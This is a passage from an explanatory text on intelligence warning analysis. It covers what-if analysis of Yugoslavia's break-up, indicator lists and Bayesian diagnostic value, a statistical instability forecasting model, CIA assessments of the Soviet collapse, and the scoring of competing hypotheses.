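A what-if on the war would have had a fair chance of exposing the weak premise. Analysts would have assumed that Serbia was fighting in Croatia in late 1991 and asked where the troops came from. Either Kosovo had stayed quiet or Serbia had found other fighters, and both were plausible given what the agencies already knew. The largest Albanian party in Kosovo still professed non-violence, although it had begun to warn that it might not be able to continue. Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia could supply fighters, and the drafters expected Serbia to stir up uprisings among them. Yugoslavia's defence system had also given each republic a militia alongside the national army, so that the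 country could resist an invasion. The CIA's March 1991 paper, written five months after the estimate, noted that this arrangement laid the groundwork for civil war.

The paper even outlined the pathway to war, describing the most plausible scenario as one in which Serbia, with help from Serb minorities elsewhere, seized disputed territory for a greater Serbia. It covered this in a few sentences, with no stages or signs to watch for, then gave reasons why Serbia would hold back.

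An office cannot write a what-if for every outcome it doubts, and it has to choose among them without hindsight. A reasonable rule would be to choose the outcome that would do the most damage if the office had wrongly dismissed it. Under that rule, an office in October 1990 would have chosen the war, because a government that fails to foresee a peaceful compromise may lose an opportunity but will not have to improvise a response to mass killing.

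### How policymakers received the estimate

The estimate leaked to the *New York Times* within six weeks. Van Heuven, who wrote the introduction to the National Intelligence Council's collection, recalls that working-level officials in the State Department's European bureau took it seriously. People at the policy level called it overblown and "greeted [it] with disdain". Warren Zimmermann, the ambassador in Belgrade, worried that such a flat prediction would discourage American efforts to prevent the worst.

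Washington was busy because Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up. James Dobbins, then a senior State Department official for Europe, told Treverton and Miles that he and his colleagues would have looked at the estimate and put the problem aside. The estimate's long lead time, which should have been a strength, made the problem easier to postpone.

Some of the most important officials knew Yugoslavia well. Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, had been ambassador there, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had served in Belgrade as an air force attaché. Treverton and Miles suggest that this familiarity may have made it hard for them to accept that the country was finished. David Gompert, who worked under Scowcroft, rejected the idea that policymakers had listened selectively. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, argued instead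 that they knew the history too well to believe that the United States could fix the conflict.

Gompert complained that the estimate confirmed what he knew and left out what he needed, a course of action whose consequences would not be horrible. Dobbins wanted it to include pressure points. Robert Hutchings, another White House official, wanted scenarios for managing the break-up once people had accepted that it was coming. Van Heuven thought these criticisms were unfair because the estimate was not meant to advise on policy, and with more material it would probably have lost the agencies' unanimous support.

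He did regret that the drafters had not considered how European governments would respond after Yugoslavia fell apart. They had judged only whether those governments would act to keep it together, and concluded that they would not. Many American officials went on to assume that Europe would handle the crisis. Weighing the consequences of each pathway would have raised the question of Europe's response. Treverton and Miles doubt that an answer would have changed much, since officials badly wanted the problem to be Europe's.

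### A pathway's probability and the event's

Even a complete what-if leaves out something that readers will want to know, which is how likely the event is. By assuming that it has happened, the analysts have set that question aside. They can still compare the pathways with one another, using the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

P(pathway, if the event happens) = P(pathway) ÷ P(event)

This holds for any pathway that ends in the event. In the fixed exchange rate example, two offices that follow the country could agree about how a devaluation would come about but differ by a factor of ten about how likely it is.

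| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| The government runs out of dollars | 6% | 0.6% |
| A new minister devalues by choice | 3% | 0.3% |
| Any other route | 1% | 0.1% |
| Devaluation by any route | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a shortage of dollars was the cause, if the government devalues | 60% | 60% |

Both offices would write the same what-if paper, with a shortage of dollars as the leading explanation. A reader could not tell from the paper whether to expect a devaluation once in ten years or once in a hundred. The analysts would have to estimate that separately, for example by counting how often governments in a similar position have given up a fixed rate.

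They could also try to estimate each pathway step by step. Suppose that running out of dollars takes four steps: the oil price falls sharply, savers rush to buy dollars, the neighbour refuses a loan, and the cabinet devalues instead of closing the banks. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole pathway is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6 per cent. Adding that the cabinet makes its announcement at a weekend, with an 80 per cent chance, lowers the figure to 5 per cent. Yet a story with a weekend announcement is more vivid, and many readers will find it more convincing.

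Heuer's explanation in his book is that people tend to judge a scenario by something like the average probability of its steps, so the likely steps make up for the unlikely ones. If a pathway has three steps at 90 per cent and one at 20 per cent, the average is about 73 per cent, which sounds promising, but the product is about 15 per cent. No pathway can be more probable than its least probable step.

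The opposite mistake is to dismiss an event because one pathway to it has only a 6 per cent chance. The event is at least as probable as any one pathway, and may be much more probable. If there were eight pathways like the one above, no two of which could happen together, the chance of a devaluation would be about 50 per cent, even though each pathway is improbable. Analysts rarely know how many pathways they have missed, so a short list is weak evidence that an event is unlikely.

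Merely explaining an outcome can make people think it more likely, so the analysts should write down their estimate before and after the exercise and give a reason for any change. They have a good reason to raise the figure if they discovered that the neighbour has already refused another loan, but should leave it unchanged if they only have a clearer picture of the night of 30 November.

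## Indicator lists and how much an indicator can show

A what-if exercise gives analysts indicators to watch for, such as a widening gap between the official and street prices of a dollar. Analysts have to choose these indicators before the event because afterwards almost anything that preceded it can look like a sign.

Pherson Associates (2012), the training firm of Heuer's co-author, strictly describes an indicator of X as a set of conditions, facts or events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless X occurred. This standard excludes much of what analysts would expect to see before X. For example, a central bank that is about to devalue will almost certainly deny it, but central banks with no plans to devalue issue the same denial, so analysts learn almost nothing from it.

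### The primer's procedure

The CIA's primer gives one procedure, whether analysts use an indicator list by itself or alongside another technique.

1. Identify rival hypotheses or scenarios.
2. For each one, write a separate list of the activities, statements or events to expect.
3. Review the lists regularly and note which indicators have changed.
4. Judge which scenario is most likely by the number of indicators that have changed.

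The primer also suggests listing, for each scenario, signs that the development is not coming, and describes this second list as particularly useful in a what-if analysis. For the exchange rate, the second list might include a new loan from the rich neighbour, or a month in which the central bank buys more dollars than it sells. Analysts who list only the signs of a crisis will look for those and may pay little attention to good news.

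An indicator list can also make a disagreement more productive. Two analysts who disagree about whether the president will devalue the currency can often agree on what each of them would expect to see by June.

The primer's example is a matrix for tracking political instability in one country. Its rows are indicators, grouped under the government's capacity and legitimacy, opposition activity, the economy, environmental problems and events that could trigger a crisis. Its columns are successive periods, and analysts record in each cell how serious a concern the indicator is. A manager can read along a row to see whether one problem is getting worse, or down a column to see whether several are bad at once. But the matrix tracks only one outcome, instability. A weak economy and a restless opposition are also common in countries whose governments last for decades, and without a competing list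 of indicators for governments that survive, analysts can't tell how worried to be.

Published intelligence often gives the reader no indicators. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce looked at twenty CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Five used alternative scenarios, and most of these papers gave no concrete indicators of which scenario was becoming more likely.

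### Discarding what fits every scenario

Heuer and Pherson recommend testing a draft list before anyone relies on it. Analysts rate how likely each indicator is to appear under its own scenario and under every other scenario, on a scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. They discard indicators that are likely under all of them. The best indicators are highly likely under one scenario and highly unlikely under the rest. If a scenario loses most of its indicators, the analysts have to think of better ones or admit that they could not recognise that scenario if it happened.

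For the exchange rate, the ratings might look like this.

| Indicator | The dollars run out | A new minister devalues by choice | The rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank denies any plan to devalue | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
| The neighbour refuses a loan | Highly likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The finance minister complains that exports cost too much abroad | Unlikely | Highly likely | Unlikely |
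| Importers hurry to pay off their dollar debts | Highly likely | Likely | Unlikely |

The denial comes off the list. The importers' hurry stays because, although it fits both devaluation scenarios, it helps distinguish them from one in which the exchange rate holds.

An indicator can pass this test and still be of little use. Slides by Proactive Worldwide (2019), a competitive-intelligence company, cite Heuer and Pherson's textbook for ranking indicators by observability, diagnosticity and timeliness. A minister's private remarks might settle the question, but the office may have no way to hear them. The departure of Soviet advisers' families from Syria in 1973 was observable and fairly diagnostic, but Israel learned of it only two days before the war.

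Charts of this kind are older than the textbook. In the early 1960s, Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology* charted 28 of 123 warning indicators against seven hypotheses, from a premeditated surprise attack to an army suppressing a conflict at home. The results were easy to misread. A reader's letter about the study pointed out a mistake that the reader could not have caught without the charts. Ramsey and Boerner had linked a standdown of tactical aircraft (a pause in flying) to limited war, but in their charts they had judged it to be evidence against all three of the hypotheses concerned.

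### What one indicator does to a probability

Ratings in words leave open how much an indicator should change anyone's mind. Diagnostic value puts a number on it:

diagnostic value = P(indicator, if the event is coming) ÷ P(indicator, if it is not)

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × diagnostic value

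Suppose an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening, which is realistic for a serious political crisis. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues found in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) that instability began in 1.9 per cent of about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year) between 1955 and 2003. Suppose also that an indicator appears in 80 per cent of cases where the event follows and in 10 per cent of cases where it does not.

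In 1,000 such cases, the event is coming in 20, and the indicator appears in 16 of them. It also appears in 98 of the other 980. The office therefore sees the indicator 114 times, and on 16 of those occasions the event follows:

16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 0.14

The probability has risen sevenfold, from 2 to 14 per cent, but the event is still unlikely. The office started with odds of 1 to 49, and a diagnostic value of 8 raises them to 8 to 49. Many people expect a larger rise from an indicator that appears in 80 per cent of true cases, because they forget how heavily the quiet cases outnumber the true ones.

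The absence of an indicator is also evidence, provided the analysts would have noticed the indicator if it had appeared. It is absent in 4 of the 20 true cases and 882 of the 980 false ones, so its absence lowers the probability from 2 per cent to just under 0.5 per cent.

The 10 per cent estimate of how often the indicator appears in false cases is the least reliable figure here. An office can count how often an indicator preceded past crises, but it has less reason to study quiet years, when the same indicator may have appeared and no crisis followed. If the true rate is 20 per cent, seeing the indicator raises the probability only to about 8 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the probability rises to about 25 per cent.

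### Two indicators, or the same one twice

The office now sees a second indicator, which also appears in 80 per cent of true cases and 10 per cent of false ones. If the two indicators are independent within each group, the second will appear at those same rates among cases that showed the first. On average, 12.8 of the 16 true cases and 9.8 of the 98 false ones will then show both, and the probability rises to 57 per cent.

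The new indicator may instead repeat the old one. For example, two newspapers might report that the neighbour has refused a loan, both relying on the same official. Every case, true or false, that produced one report also produced the other, so the probability stays at 14 per cent.

Most real pairs fall in between. When savers rush to buy dollars, they push up the street price, so the rush and the wider price gap tend to occur together. Suppose once the rush has begun, the gap widens in 90 per cent of true cases and 60 per cent of false ones. The gap's diagnostic value is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises only from 14 to 20 per cent.

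| What the office has seen | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| One indicator | 14% |
| The same indicator, reported twice | 14% |
| Two indicators that tend to arrive together | 20% |
| Two independent indicators | 57% |

When a matrix has several rows under one heading, analysts can easily mistake related indicators for independent ones. Inflation, capital flight and food shortages, for example, may all be effects of one collapse in export income. An analyst who treats them as independent will then badly overestimate the danger.

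### Counting the indicators that have changed

The primer's last step is to judge scenarios by how many of their indicators have changed. This is sound only if the indicators are independent and about equally strong, and the scenarios' lists are about the same length. A scenario with twenty indicators will usually have more changes than one with five, whatever is happening in the country.

One strong indicator can raise a probability more than many weak ones. Ten independent indicators with a diagnostic value of 1.1 each would together raise a 2 per cent probability to about 5 per cent, while a single indicator with a value of 8 would raise it to 14 per cent.

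A simple count of changes also leaves out the indicators that have not changed. Suppose a list has five independent indicators, each with an 80 per cent chance of changing if the event is coming and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Two have changed, and the other three have not, although they have had time to. If the event were coming, about four should have changed by now. The two changes multiply the odds by 64, but the three absences divide them by about 91, which leaves the probability at 1.4 per cent, lower than the starting probability. If one more indicator changed, it would rise to 34 per cent.

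A count is still useful because it is quick and any reader can check it. An office can improve it by counting indicators with a common cause as one, and by writing down beforehand how many changes it expects under each scenario by a given date.

### Old cases, slow movement and false alarms

Analysts usually take their indicators from past cases, so they may miss a new kind of change. Artner and colleagues raise this problem with a CIA assessment they otherwise liked, which gave policymakers indicators for tracking the spread of a form of instability. They note that historical precedents may or may not signal a future break. The CIA's analysts partly addressed this by also giving readers a guide to when a historical comparison was valid. What-if analysis can also help, because analysts can derive indicators from a pathway that no country has yet followed. But then they have no past cases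 to count, and can only guess at their equivalents of the 80 and 10 per cent. Guesses may be all that anyone has for a change without precedent, such as a loss of human influence to AI systems.

Indicators are also supposed to help analysts notice slow change. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer warns that an analyst who works on the same subject for a long time may miss the significance of incremental changes, and it recommends an indicator list as the remedy. The remedy fails if analysts compare each reading only with the last one. Suppose dollars on the street cost 10 per cent more than the official price, and this premium grows by 4 per cent of its own size each quarter. An office that reacts only when the premium grows by more than 5 per cent in a quarter will never react, though the premium doubles in four and a half years. An office that had decided at the outset to reopen its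 judgement when the premium reached 20 per cent would be doing so by then.

The ratings in the instability matrix can drift in the same way. An analyst's idea of a moderate concern can change as conditions in the country change, and it could change considerably over a decline as long as the Soviet Union's.

A threshold of 20 per cent is arbitrary, as any fixed threshold would be, but it still stops the drift. A more serious problem is that conditions change. If the government taxes purchases of dollars, a premium of 20 per cent might become normal. The office should then move the threshold and record the date and the reason, so that later readers can see whether it has repeatedly moved the threshold in the same direction.

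False alarms are harder to deal with because they follow from the rarity of the events. Suppose an office watches fifty countries, each with a 2 per cent chance of a crisis this year, and raises an alarm whenever it sees an indicator that appears in 80 per cent of countries heading for a crisis and 10 per cent of the others. In an average year it will raise about five false alarms and fewer than one true one. Analysts who worry about raising false alarms know that after a few years of this, their readers may well stop reading.

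If the office waited for two independent indicators before raising an alarm, it would raise a false alarm only about once every two years, but it would miss 36 per cent of real crises instead of 20 per cent. Any choice of threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed crises, though a better indicator would reduce it.

Reporting a probability instead of an alarm also helps, because it lets the reader decide what the risk justifies. At 14 per cent, a precaution that would reliably prevent the loss is worth taking if it costs less than about a seventh of that loss. A telephone call to the neighbour's finance ministry easily meets that condition, while evacuating an embassy may not. Readers who think this way will not feel deceived when nothing happens, but not all readers will. A minister who has cancelled two foreign trips for nothing may remember the cancellations and forget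 that the stated probability was low.

### A list tested against quiet years

Goldstone and colleagues, working for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, compared the years before crises with years that led to none, which offices seldom do with a hand-made list of indicators. They counted civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democracy or of the state as instability. They matched each of 117 onsets with three country-years, chosen at random from countries in the same region that had stayed stable in the same year. Then they looked for variables that separated the two groups two years ahead.

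They tried many candidates and kept four:

- the type of regime, in five categories that depend on how the country chooses its leader and how freely people can compete for power;
- infant mortality, relative to the world average that year;
- major armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states;
- state-led discrimination against at least one minority.

Regime type was by far the strongest predictor of the four. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were over thirty times higher in a partial democracy with factionalism, where polarised blocs treat politics as a winner-take-all contest, than in a full autocracy. Inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil exports added nothing significant once the four variables were in the model, although analysts might reasonably have put any of them on a list compiled by hand.

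The model correctly classified slightly over 80 per cent of both the onsets and the stable cases. Accuracy fell to about 75 per cent when it forecast four years ahead. Goldstone and colleagues then ranked nearly all the world's eligible countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights, and treated a place in the top fifth as a warning.

| | Instability began two years later | The country stayed stable |
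|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 |
| The rest | 3 | 992 |

The warnings covered 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86 per cent, and 19 per cent of the stable country-years. The diagnostic value was therefore about 4.5, well below the imaginary indicator's 8. A country in the top fifth had about a 7 per cent chance of instability, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a country outside it. There were thirteen false warnings for every true one, so the model was most useful for showing an office which countries it could safely leave alone. The false warnings look less of a problem over a longer period, because Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half the countries that entered the riskiest tenth would see instability within five years.

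The test was also easier than it appears. Goldstone and colleagues chose the four variables using data up to 2003, so they had already used most of the onsets they "predicted" to build the model. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to them. Three of those four fell in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are a very small sample.

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same years that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and the model performed relatively poorly in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline, and two other forecasting models had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

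A statistical model can therefore go out of date just as a hand-made list can, but outsiders could measure this model's decline because Goldstone and colleagues had published its variables, cut-off and results. An office that judges by eye from a coloured matrix could lose accuracy for years without anyone noticing. Researchers can also repair or replace a model. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, used the Task Force's data to build one-year and two-year forecasts from only three predictors: type of government, infant mortality and years since the last instability.

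Variables like these change slowly, so they can help an office decide which countries to watch but are of little use in predicting whether a government will fall in a particular month. A hand-made list can include specific events, such as a refused loan or a regiment leaving its barracks. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes statistical models as a supplement to analysts' traditional work, and Bayes' rule is one way to combine the two. The office takes its starting probability from the model and revises it when an indicator appears.

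Suppose the indicator with rates of 80 and 10 per cent is a run on the banks. It would raise the probability of instability from 7 to about 38 per cent in a country in the top fifth, and from 0.3 to about 2 per cent in a country outside it. This assumes that bank runs are equally strong evidence in both groups and are not just another effect of the four variables. If that is roughly right, a bank run should lead the office to re-examine its analytic line on a country in the top fifth, but barely change its view of a country outside it.

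## Slow decline as a warning problem: the Soviet Union

Most warning work concerns attacks. An attacker hides the preparations and picks a day, and soon afterwards everyone knows whether the warning was right. When a state weakens over fifteen years, analysts have no plan to uncover and no date to watch. They can report each year that the state will survive another year, and they will be right until it collapses.

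Those correct reports can add up to a poor warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling in each of five years, 3 per cent in each of the next five and 10 per cent in each of the four after that. An office that says "not this year" never runs more than a one-in-ten risk of being wrong. But the chance that the regime survives all fourteen years is

0.99⁵ × 0.97⁵ × 0.9⁴ = 0.54

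so it is almost as likely to fall as to last.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the CIA has since declassified much of what its analysts wrote beforehand. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996) reprints dated excerpts from 36 papers to answer the charge that the agency had missed the decline. MacEachin chose the excerpts and was defending his own work, since he had run the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989. The excerpts are still the easiest way to check what analysts wrote and when.

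### Did analysts see the trends?

The CIA saw the economic trend early. In June 1977 Stansfield Turner, then its head, told Congress that the Soviet Union had grown by adding ever more labour and capital to make up for using them inefficiently, and that it could not keep this up for another ten years. Two years later he said the growth rate would inevitably keep falling through most of the 1980s. The CIA estimated that Soviet output grew by around 5 per cent a year in the late 1960s, slightly under 2 per cent in the early 1980s and less than 1.5 per cent in 1987.

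In August 1979 analysts also wrote that economic and national grievances had already combined to produce large demonstrations in the Baltic republics and Ukraine, and that hard times would make ethnic conflict worse. In December 1982 they reported that Soviet officials were more worried about popular discontent and corruption than they had been for 25 years. By September 1988 they thought a sizable part of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had good reason to want to get rid of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985. They expected a confrontation, and within days Gorbachev had pushed several of the Politburo's older members into retirement.

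The excerpts contain much less on health. Analysts mentioned a perceived fall in the quality of life in 1982 and growing alcohol abuse in 1985, but no excerpt gives a death rate or mentions infant mortality, one of the four variables that Goldstone and colleagues later found useful for forecasting instability. Analysts may have covered infant mortality in papers that MacEachin left out.

### Did they judge that the regime might fail?

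Judgements about the regime's survival, taken alone, show a different record. The table combines MacEachin's excerpts with the original texts of the later papers.

| Date | What analysts wrote about the regime's survival |
|---|---|
| August 1979 | Present policies would probably not threaten the state's stability in the short run, but discontent could have severe political consequences later |
| December 1982 | Police powers and the public's habit of obedience should allow the regime to contain open dissent |
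| November 1985 | Tensions could seriously threaten the regime's stability "at some unforeseeable future time" |
| April 1986 | The regime would be able to contain tensions "for the foreseeable future" |
| April 1989 | Nationalist movements, if unchecked, "could threaten to tear the system apart" |
| September 1989 | Without market reform, the system would probably move towards revolution, a hard-right takeover or piecemeal break-up |
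| November 1989 | The turmoil would probably be manageable for the next two years |
| November 1990 | "The Soviet Union as we have known it is finished" |
| April 1991 | By the end of the decade, "if not earlier", some republics would be independent and the rest a confederation |
| May 1991 | The current political system was doomed, whatever happened |

The November 1985 sentence, from a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies, is the first in this record to name a threat to the regime itself. The agencies said only that they did "not exclude the possibility", so no event could have proved them wrong. Analysts did not treat the danger as current until 1989.

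For most of the preceding decade, analysts assumed that the regime could contain the effects of the trends they reported. They had reasons to believe this, since the regime had survived famine, purges and a German invasion. But their own reporting had begun to undermine the assumption. In one paper of December 1982, analysts based their confidence partly on the population's traditional passivity. In another paper from the same office that month, they wrote that the population had become more demanding and "less pliable", and that the regime had fewer resources for keeping order. Analysts can report every trend correctly and still not examine their assumption that the system will withstand them all.

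The agencies also failed to connect the economy with Soviet weapons programmes. In April 1986 MacEachin's office calculated what the Soviet Union would have to spend to build the strategic forces projected in a forthcoming joint estimate. Even the lower projection required this spending to grow by 11 per cent a year, while analysts expected the economy to grow by less than 2.5 per cent. MacEachin tried to record a dissent, but the estimate went out without it.

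The speculative CIA paper *Gorbachev's Domestic Gambles and Instability in the USSR* finally examined the premises in September 1989. In it, one senior analyst set out three bets Gorbachev was making and asked what had to be true for each to succeed.

- Dialogue and limited concessions would satisfy the non-Russian republics. The analyst thought many non-Russians wanted more than Moscow could grant while keeping a strong union.
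- The government could put off raising prices until it had stabilised its finances. The analyst expected the stabilisation to fail, and noted that the budget deficit had grown from an average of 17 billion roubles a year in 1981–85 to a projected 126 billion in 1989.
- The party could give up issuing orders and lead by persuasion, while elected councils took over much of its power. The analyst expected the party to lose its grip before the councils could govern.

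If market reform failed, one likely result was "Ottomanization", the analyst's term for the country falling further behind the West while the republics broke away one by one. This was close to a key assumptions check, although the assumptions were Gorbachev's, not the agency's. CIA's *Thoughts on the Soviet Internal Crisis*, dated 28 September 1989, concluded more bluntly that if present trends continued, either a return to repression or a revolt that threatened the system was highly likely.

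Two months later, in November 1989, the agencies took a calmer view in a joint estimate, which the CIA has since released. Most analysts thought that concessions and warnings would probably weaken the Baltic drive for secession. The head of the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence disagreed and saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would progressively lose control within two years. Lithuania declared independence the following March. In November 1990, a month after forecasting Yugoslavia's break-up, the agencies conceded that their joint estimates had overstated Moscow's ability to contain the republics.

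MacEachin's excerpts skip from September 1989 to April 1991, so they leave out both the estimate that called the turmoil manageable and the admission that it was wrong. The omission is partly excusable because his subject was the CIA's own papers and the agency's chief analyst had dissented from the estimate, but he did include the joint estimate of 1985.

### Did policymakers act?

The analysis at least sometimes reached the top of the government. Matlock (1985), in *Draft National Intelligence Estimate*, told the national security adviser that CIA analysts had just made the same points to President Reagan in person. He recommended reading the draft "if time allows". In April 1991 the White House made a request similar to a what-if, when Gompert and Hewett (1991), in *The Gorbachev Succession*, asked the CIA for a closely held paper on what might trigger a change of leader.

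The effect of the analysis is harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that in May 1991 the CIA was telling the first President Bush that Gorbachev was politically finished, while the administration was still trying to prop him up. Officials could have ignored the warning, or they could have believed it and supported Gorbachev anyway. The CIA had argued in its September 1989 paper that each extra year of his rule made it harder for reactionaries to reverse his reforms, which gave officials who accepted the argument a good reason to support him even if they expected him to lose power.

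MacEachin concluded that communication between the CIA and policymakers had been poor at best and for long periods had not worked at all. He inferred this mainly from how many former officials later misdescribed what the agency had told them. The inference is weak because people forget papers they have read, and some of those officials had reasons to prefer an account in which nobody had warned them.

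### The quarrel over the record

Critics began calling the CIA's work a failure soon after the break-up. MacEachin names Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan as perhaps the most influential of them. He also cites a 1995 editorial in which the *New York Times* said the CIA had mistaken an economic wreck for an economic power. The economist Anders Åslund argued more carefully that if the Soviet economy had really been growing by nearly 2 per cent a year, there would have been little need for reform and Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense. Herbert Meyer, a former assistant to the CIA's director, said that an economy with worsening food shortages could not be growing at the rates the agency reported.

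MacEachin answered that gross national product counts whatever an economy makes, including tanks and goods that nobody buys, so output can grow while living standards fall. That is correct, and it explains how the CIA could report both at once. But the agency did invite misunderstanding. In a March 1989 paper, analysts wrote that the Soviet economy had at one time reached almost 60 per cent of the size of America's. This figure was the average of two estimates, made by different methods, that differed by more than 25 percentage points. MacEachin concedes that the CIA almost certainly made too little allowance for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

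An outside review supports the CIA's defenders on the trends. The House intelligence committee commissioned economists to examine the CIA's work, and in November 1991 they found that most of its reports up to 1988 on Soviet growth and general economic developments had been accurate and timely. They found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the public reports could think the CIA had described a booming economy.

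Berkowitz and Richelson went further in *The CIA Vindicated* (1995), arguing that the agency had predicted the collapse. Their evidence includes the papers of April and May 1991, which do forecast the end of the system, but only months before it came. MacEachin, by contrast, admitted that the CIA had not forecast the break-up as inevitable, in either its timing or its form. He argued that nobody could have, because it depended on choices such as the party's selection of Gorbachev. In his view, economic and social conditions made it inevitable only that "something would happen", which is too vague to count as a prediction.

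Better economic figures would not have been enough to predict whether the Soviet Union would collapse. If the CIA had estimated the Soviet economy at a third the size of America's, its analysts would still have had to judge whether a state that poor could hold together, since many poor states do.

### What the three techniques might have added

A key assumptions check in December 1982 would have had a fair chance of exposing the two papers' disagreement about public obedience, because both came from the same office. The group would have asked whether the public was as reliably passive as before, and colleagues had written that it was not. The office might then have lowered its confidence that the regime could contain unrest, though probably not by much while the police remained loyal.

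The premise that mattered more was that Soviet leaders would use as much force as they needed. Gorbachev used force, but not on the scale that holding the union together might have required. Without hindsight, a group in 1982 might not have questioned his predecessors' willingness to use it. Leonid Brezhnev, who died that year, had sent troops into Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

By April 1986 analysts had better material for a what-if analysis. If they had assumed that by 1996 the republics had left and Moscow had let them go, they would have had to work backwards to explain why Moscow did not stop them. The army might have refused to intervene, the government might have run out of money, or its leaders might have wanted something that a crackdown would have destroyed, such as economic reform.

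This last explanation leads to roughly what happened, and analysts had identified many of its elements. In a paper that month they cited the late dissident Andrei Amalrik, who thought the regime had to change to stay in power but would endanger itself by changing. They also expected that officials who felt threatened by Gorbachev's reforms might unite to bring him down. A what-if analysis could have led them to ask what would happen if he stayed. This, too, is a guess, because a group in 1986 might just as easily have discussed bread riots instead.

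Analysts already had one possible indicator. By April 1983 they had counted over 280 strikes, demonstrations and violent incidents since 1970, or roughly 20 a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Strong but Still Vulnerable, CIA Aide Says*, Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy head, said in October 1988 that the agency had counted some 600 popular disturbances since early 1987, or more than 300 a year. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, and unrest became both more common and easier to see under Gorbachev. Even so, an office that had set a threshold for unrest in 1983 would have had to reopen its judgement by 1988, instead of adjusting to each year's rise.

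Unrest alone had limited diagnostic value, because even a regime that could absorb it would have seen some. A better sign was whether local party officials sided with the protesters. Analysts reported that members of the local elite had been complicit in the December 1986 riots in Kazakhstan. In the September 1989 paper, the CIA noted that party organisations in the republics were adopting nationalist demands and that Lithuania's might break with Moscow, which it did that December. Analysts could have used an indicator list drawn up in 1987 to connect these reports, but nobody knows whether they would have listed officials siding with protesters as a sign.

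"The Soviet Cauldron", a memo of 25 April 1991 by George Kolt, then head of the Office of Soviet Analysis, contained much of what a what-if analysis requires. In the text released by the CIA, Kolt described how hard-liners might seize power, starting in Moscow by arresting or killing Boris Yeltsin, Russia's leader. He thought they would probably fail because they had too few reliable troops. He listed signs that preparations had begun, including speeches by the KGB chief and the defence minister, the removal of reform-minded officers and the smooth deployment of some 50,000 troops into the capital on 28 March.

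In August those two men helped lead a coup, which failed to capture Yeltsin and collapsed within three days. A coup is an ordinary warning problem, with plotters, troop movements and a target, and Kolt handled it well. He was much less accurate about the slower process, the breakup of the union. He expected it by the end of the decade, "if not earlier", but it happened within eight months of his forecast.

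## Do structured techniques make judgements more accurate?

Supporters of structured techniques usually argue that analysts have the same biases psychologists find in other people, that each technique is designed to counter one or more of these biases, and that analysts who use the techniques should therefore make fewer errors. Gustafson makes this case in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, describing biases as predictable features of human thinking that the techniques exist to mitigate.

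Artner and colleagues quote Heuer and Pherson as saying that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to deal with a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. Face validity means that a method looks as if it should work, judging by its design and not by tests, so a method can have it without working, as bloodletting did.

The argument that structured techniques improve accuracy by reducing bias can fail in three ways. Analysts may not have the bias, the technique may not reduce it, or reducing it may not make their judgements more accurate. Most of the relevant experiments have tested a single technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

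### How ACH works

Heuer devised ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and give it too much weight. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

Analysts list the possible explanations as the columns of a matrix and the evidence as its rows. They work row by row, rating how consistent the evidence is with each explanation, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent), and drop any row that fits every explanation equally well. Then they add up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, they check whether the ranking would change if they had misread a critical item, report their conclusions and list indicators to watch.

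The forty tanks near the border might produce this matrix.

| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Forty tanks have moved up to the border (dropped) | +2 | +2 |
| Engineers have brought bridging equipment | +2 | 0 |
| Officers have had their leave cancelled | +2 | 0 |
| The army has announced no exercise | +2 | −1 |
| The army has not called up its reservists | −2 | +1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

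The exercise is the favoured explanation, although three of the four remaining rows support an invasion. Heuer ignored supporting evidence because it often fits several explanations, whereas a contradiction can eliminate one. He took this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. But Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Hardly any single report could refute "the neighbour is about to invade".

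Suppose the five ratings, from +2 down to −2, mean that the evidence had a 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10 per cent chance of appearing if the explanation were true. If the four rows are independent, their combined probability is

invasion: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073
exercise: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.053

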